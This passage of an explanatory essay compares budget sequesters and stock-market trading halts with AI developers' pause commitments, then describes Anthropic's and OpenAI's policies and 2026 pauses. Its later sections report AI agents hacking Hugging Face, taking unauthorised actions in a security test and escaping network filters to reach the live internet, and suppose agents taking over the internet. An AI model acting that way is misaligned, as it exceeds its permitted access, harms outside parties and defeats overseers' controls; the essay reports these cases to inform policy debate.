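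The trigger was also easy to manipulate. Officials projected the deficit in August and updated the projection in October only to reflect new laws, so an agency could delay a payment to keep it out of the count. The government could also sell assets, which lowered one year's deficit without changing its spending habits. A weak economy could also push the deficit over the limit without any new decision by Congress.

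### Who may pull the trigger

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, each estimated the deficit. They sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit agency, who decided how large the cuts should be. The president then had to order exactly those cuts.

Congressman Mike Synar, who had voted against the act, sued within hours of its signing. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the Comptroller General could not have this power because he would be carrying out the law, which is the executive's job, while Congress could remove him for reasons as broad as "inefficiency". Justice White dissented, arguing that Congress was very unlikely to remove him. The majority replied that even if Congress never used its removal power, an official who wants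 to keep his job will try to please whoever can remove him, which a lower court had called "here-and-now subservience".

An outside laboratory that tests an AI developer's models would be in a similar position if the developer could decline to renew its contract.

If a court struck down the trigger, the act's fallback was for Congress to vote on the budget offices' report, so the cuts would no longer be automatic. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic trigger by giving it to the director of OMB, whom the president can dismiss. The House had originally insisted on the Comptroller General because it suspected OMB of favouring the president. To limit this bias, Congress required OMB to use CBO's technical assumptions and methods and explain any differences. Congress also used the repair of the trigger to loosen its promise, raising the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and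 moving the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

### What happened to the cuts

Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, lists five sequesters:

| Fiscal year | Cuts first ordered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Took full effect |
| 1988 | $20 billion | A budget deal replaced them after two months |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced them to about $4.6 billion |
| 1991, international programs | $191 million | Congress cancelled them, because a drafting error had caused them |
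| 1991, domestic programs | $1.4 million | Took full effect |

The last of these cuts took $13 from every million dollars in an account. In the three years with large cuts, the deficit still exceeded its limit by an average of about $60 billion.

The threat of automatic cuts did help produce one large agreement. In October 1990 OMB projected a deficit of $147.3 billion for the coming year, against a limit of $64 billion. Closing that gap would have meant cutting about a third of the spending subject to automatic cuts. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed instead on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years.

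The 1990 agreement also replaced the deficit limits with rules about Congress's own decisions, so a recession could no longer trigger cuts by itself. It capped the spending that Congress approves each year, and a "pay-as-you-go" rule required Congress to offset tax cuts and new benefits. These rules protected a bargain that both parties had already made, whereas the 1985 act had tried to force one. They worked better than the 1985 limits for most of the 1990s, although a strong economy also helped bring the budget into surplus in 1998. Once surpluses arrived, Congress passed special laws to get around the rules, and in December 2002 it cancelled the remaining pay-as-you-go penalties.

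### Cuts too painful to allow

Congress tried again in 2011, when it had to raise the legal limit on government borrowing. Under the Budget Control Act, signed on 2 August, a special committee was to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of the committee's proposed savings, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. According to Brookings' *Five myths about the sequester*, the act's designers intended the cuts to be so destructive that the committee would be sure to reach a deal to avoid them. The White House budget director, Jack Lew, had suggested automatic tax increases as well, but Republicans rejected them. Members who disliked tax increases more than spending cuts therefore had less to fear if the talks failed.

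The committee failed. Congress postponed the cuts to 1 March 2013 and reduced them by $24 billion. On that day, President Obama ordered $85 billion of cuts for the rest of the fiscal year. WKYU's *The Sequester That Wasn't Meant To Happen Begins* (2013) called the plan "a major miscalculation". A penalty that hurts both sides leads them to agree only if each prefers compromise to the penalty.

Congress then made four deals that raised the act's limits on annual spending, as *The Budget Control Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes:

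| Deal | Increase in the first year covered | Increase in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $44 billion (2014) | About $18 billion (2015) |
| 2015 | $50 billion (2016) | $30 billion (2017) |
| 2018 | $143 billion (2018) | $153 billion (2019) |
| 2019 | $168 billion (2020) | $153 billion (2021) |

Deals to raise the spending limits normally needed the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The parties found those votes by raising the limits on defence and on other programs together, so that each got something it wanted. The 60-vote requirement didn't prevent the deals, but it did make each one bigger.

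Even so, the limits probably restrained spending somewhat. CBO's *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (2019) reports that the kind of spending they covered fell by 17%, after inflation, between 2011 and 2018. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, since spending had peaked just after the 2007–2009 recession.

The act's other automatic cuts, mostly to Medicare payments, are still in effect. They were due to end in 2021, but Congress has repeatedly extended them, and some now last into 2033. OMB (2026) puts them at $38.2 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.4 billion from a 2% cut to Medicare and some other health programs. Congress could use the savings from each extension to offset new spending, so it had a reason to keep the cuts rather than repeal them.

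### A penalty that Congress always cancels

Congress revived the pay-as-you-go budget rule in 2010. The Office of Management and Budget keeps a running tally of how much new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, averaged over five and ten years. A law that adds $40 billion over ten years counts as $4 billion a year. If the tally shows a deficit increase when the congressional session ends, the president must order enough spending cuts to offset it.

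No president has ever had to order automatic cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) calculates that between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept $10.2 trillion in budgetary effects off the ten-year scorecard and erased another $6.8 trillion. The escape clause for emergencies accounts for only $2 trillion of this, most of it pandemic relief in 2020, when cutting other spending could have deepened the slump. Far more came from exemptions that Congress wrote into individual laws, so its power to override the rule did more damage than the escape clause.

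The largest cancellation followed the 2025 tax and spending law. CBO (2025) estimated in August that the rule would require $415 billion in cuts in fiscal year 2026. The tally for that year eventually reached $529 billion, although CRFB's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* says actual cuts would have been at most $200 billion.

Republicans had passed the 2025 law with a simple majority in the Senate, but cancelling the cuts took 60 votes. Congress put the cancellation into a government funding bill, which needed 60 votes anyway, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. OMB (2026) reported in January that both tallies stood at zero and that no cuts were necessary. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in February that another spending law had soon kept its own effects off the tallies.

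OMB had measured the breach and published the figure, but Congress could cancel the penalty without holding a separate vote on it. A company's board could likewise weaken a pause promise in the resolution that approves the annual budget, unless the company's charter required a separate, public vote.

### Fifteen minutes without trading

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, or "circuit breakers", after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They stop again if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day if it reaches 20%. The pause gives traders time to check the news and find buyers.

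When the Covid-19 pandemic hit, the exchanges had not used these halts since 1997, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. They stopped trading for 15 minutes each on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. South Korea's exchange similarly halts trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall. It did so on 29 July 2026, the eighth activation according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). It halted trading again on 6 November, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

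China's trading-halt rule lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

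### The magnet effect

Many people blamed the failure of China's trading halts on the "magnet effect", the supposed tendency of traders to rush to sell as prices near the threshold for a halt. A fund that needs cash by the evening might normally wait for a better price, but it will sell at once if trading is about to halt. Its sale pushes prices closer to the threshold, which gives the next fund the same reason to hurry.

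China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that another small fall would end trading. Prices also fell quickly in New York on 27 October 1997, reaching the level that closed the market about 25 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. US regulators kept the halts but moved the thresholds further apart. Neither case proves that the rule caused the rush to sell, since prices were already falling for other reasons. In China these included weak economic news and the coming end of a ban on share sales by large investors.

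A model by Hui Chen and co-authors, described by MIT Sloan, supports the theory. They compared simulated markets with and without a trading halt, and found that the halt generally lowered prices and made them more likely to reach the threshold. In Taiwan, where each share had daily price limits, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one.

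Traders may also do the opposite and avoid orders that would trigger a halt and leave them unable to trade, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges on the March 2020 halts found that traders tended to hold back just before trading stopped, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in defending their rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after reopening, but also that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most.

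The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on how a rule is designed. Traders have little reason to rush to trade before a 15-minute pause, but much more if the market may close until the next day.

### Why some rules held

| Rule | What triggered it | How long it lasted | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit limits, 1985 | Officials' forecast | A year | Congress and the president |
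| Budget Control Act, 2011 | Failure to pass a deal | Nine years at first | Congress and the president |
| Pay-as-you-go, 2010 | OMB's tally of new laws | At least a year | Congress and the president |
| US trading halts | Published share prices | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Exchanges, with their regulator's approval |
| China's trading halts | Published share prices | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | The regulator |

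Nobody with a stake in the American trading halts could adjust the trigger, and the halts applied to every exchange at once. If the New York Stock Exchange had stopped alone, traders would have gone elsewhere, and the exchange would have had a reason to drop the rule. The budget rules bound the same people who could repeal them, and the cuts, unlike a 15-minute trading halt, lasted long enough for those people to organise a repeal.

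China's rule shared most of these advantages but still failed, because its thresholds were too low and too close together for such a volatile market. The regulator was able to scrap it overnight, which was useful in this case, but a rule that is hard to repeal needs better testing beforehand.

AI pauses differ from trading halts most in their length. A company can easily sit out a fixed delay such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, but building a missing safeguard may take months. If a fixed pause ends before the safeguard is ready, someone has to decide whether to extend it, so the response is no longer automatic.

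### Could a capability threshold cause a rush?

No study seems to have tested whether AI developers would speed up as they neared a known danger threshold. A developer whose promise covers only itself has no need to act before others do, but it could still rush to release a model before a scheduled test. It could also train the model to score just below the threshold, much as an agency could delay a payment until after the August count.

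A threshold that halts every developer at once protects careful developers from losing ground while they wait, but it also creates a stronger reason to rush before the halt. Suppose one company's test result stops all new training for six months. A developer that is a month ahead when the halt begins can sell the better model for all six months and will still be a month ahead when training resumes. Each company would therefore want to finish its current model first, and the extra work would trigger the halt sooner.

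Developers might instead hold back, as traders apparently did in March 2020, if crossing the threshold would harm them more than being ahead would help. The rule's designers could encourage this by restricting the release of recently finished models as well as new training, so that developers would earn little from a last-minute model. They could also have outsiders test models at unannounced times, and introduce mild limits well below the threshold for a full halt.

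## What AI developers' written policies bind them to

AI developers write the danger thresholds that would trigger their own pauses, whereas traders cannot redefine the index that triggers a trading halt. The value of a pause promise therefore depends heavily on its wording.

### The 2023 design and its escape clause

METR proposed in 2023 that a responsible scaling policy should have five parts. A developer would state which dangerous abilities it could not yet handle, which protections those abilities would require, how it would test for them, what it would do if a model became too capable for its protections, and how it would let outsiders check that it had followed the policy and avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way. For extreme abilities, such as the ability to cause human extinction, METR thought a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely, because nobody could predict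 how long the necessary science would take.

METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. Its escape clause let a careful developer keep scaling as a last resort if careless ones raced ahead. To use the clause, the developer had to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe, describe the danger as immediate, and keep working with governments on limits that would bind itself as well as its rivals.

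Such an admission would harm the developer. Employees might resign, insurers might withdraw cover, and a government could hardly ignore a company that had called its own product catastrophically dangerous. But the developer itself would judge whether its rivals were dangerous enough. METR's wording, unlike the gold standard's wartime exception, also contains no promise to return to the old terms afterwards.

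### What Anthropic promises to do alone

In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because it no longer thought pausing alone would make the world safer. On 2 December it still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current.

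Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to every frontier developer:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
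| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that can stop most state hackers |
| Sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model will not do this |
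| Automate AI research | Run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test the model's behaviour | Make a strong argument that neither states, nor insiders, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

Most of Anthropic's plans for itself describe work to be done rather than results to be achieved, as its recommendations do. A company can complete a research project on security, for example, and still not be secure. Anthropic expects to meet its recommended standards for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee this. It says of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

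The firmest promises that developers make on their own concern disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models that explains why the benefits justify those risks. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. An outside reviewer must examine it only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. These rules cannot stop a training run, but they make it harder to continue one quietly.

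Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could match the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. The roadmap also promises a policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Goals with dates are easier to keep than a promise to halt, because the company chooses targets it thinks it can reach and missing one by a month does little harm.

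### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic's explicit promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They concern only "highly capable" models, which means models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. Whether Anthropic has to delay then depends on what it knows about its rivals:

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
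| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| At least one such rival has weak protections | Nothing |
| Too little evidence to tell | To use its best judgement |

The appendix has one more scenario, in which a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match with similar effort. In that case, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

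The promise for when Anthropic is ahead commits it to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but only while that lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and regards any lead over three months as significant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, the promise lapses after three months, whether or not the safeguards are ready. Anthropic has not defined "significant", so it could decide that the promise lapsed after one month or five. It may rarely have a long enough lead for the promise to apply, since Amodei says the leading US companies are only a few months apart.

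The promise to match careful rivals resembles the conditional pause in the game between two developers, but a single careless company cancels it. If Anthropic had four close rivals, and each had an independent 80% chance of giving it strong evidence of safety, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Anthropic must also judge its competitors' arguments, which it may see only in part, and it gains if it finds an argument weak.

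The October 2024 version required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far from a danger threshold, so uncertainty called for more caution. Under the appendix, uncertainty about rivals now releases the company from its promise to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

The threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that showing a model had not crossed an earlier version required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It redefined the threshold in April and again in July, changing the trigger for its main promises twice in under five months. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If progress would have fallen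 by half without AI tools, and the tools keep it at its old speed, the model has not crossed the threshold under the July wording, because overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim.

The usual example of a tripwire is a model that could teach a beginner to make a biological weapon. Such a model does not trigger either promise to delay unless it can also automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep safeguards on such a model, but it no longer promises to halt if those safeguards prove inadequate.

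If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals would create the danger anyway, it has to publish that reasoning. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. The policy keeps much of METR's public admission but drops the requirement to have exhausted the alternatives first. A company that had lobbied only half-heartedly for regulation could satisfy Anthropic's rule by describing what it did.

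Anthropic may also pause when no promise requires it to, and it added wording in April 2026 to make this clear. This discretion does not commit the company to pausing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the November delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

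In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI makes a blunter promise to "halt further development" if a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework sets this threshold and a lower "High" one for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

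OpenAI defines that standard itself. Read literally, the halt ends once the company has specified what the safeguards should be, although the framework separately requires safeguards while such a model is being developed. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises them on safeguards. Even so, the promise is firmer than Anthropic's in that it applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead and covers weapons as well as automated research.

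The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another company had already released a similar one. The Decoder describes the condition as a rival's release of a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and adds that OpenAI may relax its requirements only if overall risk does not rise. OpenAI would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and, as with METR's clause, announce the change.

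The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. Suppose one company's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a disastrous attack to 10%, and each further model with weakened safeguards adds half a percentage point. Five more developers could each argue that their own model made no meaningful difference, but together they would raise the chance to 12.5%. The rule that OpenAI must stay stricter than its rival limits how far safeguards can weaken, but a company can obey it by being only slightly stricter than the worst developer.

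OpenAI's promise first applied in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already revising its rules. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of an advanced training run before continuing it. Revising a rule when it first has to be applied may improve it, because that is when a developer learns most about it, but that is also when the developer has the strongest reason to weaken it.

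Google DeepMind's promises are looser. In its first framework, in 2024, it planned to pause development or release, or to add further protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. It could therefore add protocols and continue without pausing. In 2025 it added that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies have now made some safeguards depend on their competitors, so a weak policy at one gives the others grounds to loosen theirs.

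### Twelve frameworks compared

Outside researchers have tried to measure how much such documents promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

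One criterion is whether a developer commits to stop development if it cannot bring its controls up to the required level, and not to resume until it can. Four companies got the top score of 50%, and most of the others got 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify important steps like pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and an outsider who does not know that limit cannot tell whether a developer has exceeded it.

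These scores depend on a demanding benchmark, which one of the study's authors helped to write, and on subjective judgements about wording. They measure only what companies have written down, so a company with a vague policy might still pause readily. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Even with these limitations, the vague wording fails as a commitment device, because a developer that says only that it "may consider" pausing cannot break its promise.

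Precise wording makes it easier to show that a company has broken its policy. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months, and the company later reported that it had completed one set three days late. Nobody could have identified that delay as a breach if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

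### What California's law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of these written policies legally binding. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If it doesn't follow the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is complying. Similarly, developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code that requires them to give regulators such a framework.

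SB 53 therefore supplies an enforcer whom the company did not choose and cannot dismiss. But the law lets the developer decide what to promise. The developer has to describe its thresholds and safeguards but need not promise to halt at any of them. A specific promise creates more ways to break the law than a vague one, so lawyers may advise a company to promise less.

The fine is also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A court might count each day or each model as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A ruling that the company had broken its promise might do more damage than the fine, especially among customers and staff who had relied on it.

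Developers may also keep their strongest promises outside the document that the law covers. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the Californian and European rules. It distinguishes this from its *Preparedness Framework*, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents. The attorney general may be unable to enforce a promise to halt that appears only in the voluntary document.

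Finally, a developer can amend its framework whenever it likes. California's SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a threshold, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. By contrast, the central bank that Clayton and Schaab describe must give notice before a change takes effect. Anthropic holds itself to a slightly stricter rule than SB 53's, publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

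### Who judges, acts, overrides and punishes

| Question | Anthropic's promises to delay | OpenAI's promise to halt | SB 53's duty to follow a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the trigger? | Anthropic, including its view of its rivals | OpenAI | The developer at first, and a court if the state sues |
| Who acts? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer; the attorney general can sue |
| Who can override it, and at what cost? | Anthropic, by publishing a new version and a record of the changes | OpenAI, by revising its framework, or by announcing that a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards | The developer, by amending the framework and publishing a reason within 30 days |
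| Who is hurt by a breach, and can they punish it? | Mainly the public, which has no direct remedy in the policy | Mainly the public, which has no direct remedy in the framework | Mainly the public; the state can seek up to $1 million per violation |

California could make overrides harder, without writing the thresholds itself, by requiring each model to meet the framework in force when its training began. A developer could still correct a mistaken threshold, but only for later models. However, the present fines might not stop a developer that badly wanted to release a model from breaking the old framework.

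## What AI developers have done with their pause promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, before any of its models had clearly crossed a threshold that would have required a halt. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training anyway, after their models took harmful actions on real computer systems.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. In effect, it had promised to stop until it had safeguards it had yet to specify. It hoped that by the time those models arrived, the danger would be plain and governments would help.

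Anthropic implemented its ASL-3 standard fairly successfully. It built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it met the remaining requirements with manageable effort. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies.

The problems arose at the higher levels. When Anthropic announced the new policy, it explained that its tests could not show that the risk was either low or high, which is the grey zone that Karnofsky describes. A long laboratory trial of biological risks also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently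 not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Outsiders might never have noticed the loose definition, so withdrawing the promise openly was at least more honest.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He mainly wanted to correct flaws in the design. He gives the politics less weight than the company did in its announcement, because he already knew before 2026 that the prospects for regulation were poor.

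One flaw of the old rule was that it put pressure on the staff who judged the thresholds. If they concluded that a model had crossed the next one, the company might have to stop for years. Suppose the threshold is 50, and one reasonable way of scoring the tests gives 45 while another gives 55. The staff can accept 55 if it only means adding some filters, but if it means a two-year halt, everyone up to the chief executive has a reason to ask whether 45 is the better reading, and the answer can shift without anyone lying. The staff would be like the central banker in Lohmann's model, who gives way before anyone overrules him.

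Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this worry. The company chose caution in May 2025, when the evidence was unclear, but it could do so without a halt. Nobody knows what it would have concluded from equally unclear evidence if caution had meant halting.

Karnofsky also thought the policy's later goals were unachievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would have abilities that called for protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to build that protection in time, except by pausing for perhaps years or by making security so strict that it amounted to a pause. That left staff to gamble on long-shot projects or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. ASL-3 had worked better because it was hard but achievable and gave busy people in many departments a shared reason to help. Even so, he suspects its emphasis on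 protecting model weights drew attention away from duller security work.

Karnofsky adds that the policy was always revisable. Anthropic had warned in it that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is a betrayal. He says he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat it as permanent.

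Finally, he doubts that a unilateral pause would do much good. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. Governments might have responded to a pause backed by clear evidence of danger, but they would more likely have seen one based on ambiguous evidence as a false alarm. He accepts that pausing unilaterally to sound the alarm may someday be Anthropic's best option, but he wants the company to decide that when the time comes, which economists would call a preference for discretion.

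### The critics' reply

Critics answer that people had already acted on the promise. Some joined Anthropic because it had said it would stop, and others trusted it more than its rivals or supported it in public. Amodei's November 2026 essay supports this, although he was making a different point. He writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. If the pause promise was one of those practices, it helped Anthropic recruit staff for more than two years, and the company withdrew it without ever having paused because of it.

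The warning in the text is only a partial defence. Careful readers could learn from it that the promise might end, but most people who rely on a promise have not read its amendment clause.

The critics also argue that when a company drops a promise before it binds, people learn to discount the next one. The chance that a company will pause is the chance that its promise still exists when the trigger is met, multiplied by the chance that the company then keeps it. If outsiders put these at, say, 90% and 70%, their estimate of the chance of a pause is 63%. After watching a company withdraw one promise, they might lower the first figure to 50%, which reduces their overall estimate to 35%, even if they think the company is as willing as before to keep a promise that is still in force.

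Karnofsky and the critics disagree about the tradeoff between credibility and flexibility. The timing of the change doesn't show who is right, because a company might revise its rule as the hard thresholds approached either because it had learned from experience or because it was starting to feel tempted to break the rule. Changing a rule in advance need not harm its credibility. In Clayton and Schaab's model, a central bank can safely loosen next year's target as long as it keeps this year's in force. Anthropic changed its rule before reaching the higher levels, but it replaced the old version without such a notice period.

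Anthropic's replacement for the old rule is better evidence. Karnofsky's argument about the pressure on staff supports giving the judgement to an outsider who would lose nothing by a halt at least as well as it supports dropping the halt. Anthropic introduced regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review, but kept the judgement for itself.

His argument about unreachable goals is harder to answer. An outside judge could not have made security against state hackers possible and would only have made the halt more certain. Critics can reply that a pause promise is meant for exactly this case, when the danger arrives before the safeguards. Whether Anthropic was right therefore depends on whether a halt by one company makes the world safer, which Karnofsky denies.

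### The employees' petition

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Two incidents at Anthropic came to light late that month. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The incidents prompted the employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the signatories included Amodei, two of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and that both companies endorsed the petition within hours.

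According to the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, critics called the petition naive about China, an empty show of virtue, or an attempt by the industry to shape its own regulation. They also pointed out that the companies could, in theory, stop the work themselves instead of asking Washington to stop it.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Some people in the industry credited the petition for these pauses, but the incidents explain them at least as well, since a company whose models have just attacked outsiders has to find out why before it trains them further.

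These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for any company to slow down alone, but they do not show that a company could sustain a pause for six months. Both companies were also in trouble at about the same time, so neither spent long falling behind a rival without problems of its own.

OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, the tools automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and calls a human. Both systems resemble a stock exchange's trading halt more than a pause promise does, because they respond to a particular event without waiting for executives to meet. They also halt only a task or a run, which is far easier for a company to accept than halting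 its next model.

### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei recalls that when people proposed a pause in 2023, he could not see what developers would do with the extra time. Studying those early models to learn how to control advanced ones seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong.

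He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that spending even "an extra year or two" on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

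Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that the company follows its commitments and report incidents. This means they could reveal a breach, but the plan gives them no power to halt training.

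The essay did not restore the promise Anthropic dropped in February. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause with rival developers. Some employees had resigned, and former researchers were issuing public warnings. An offer to slow down if others do is easier to keep than a promise to stop alone. But as in the game between two developers, each company needs a way to see whether the other has stopped.

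### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the public internet. It was supposed to be using an offline copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

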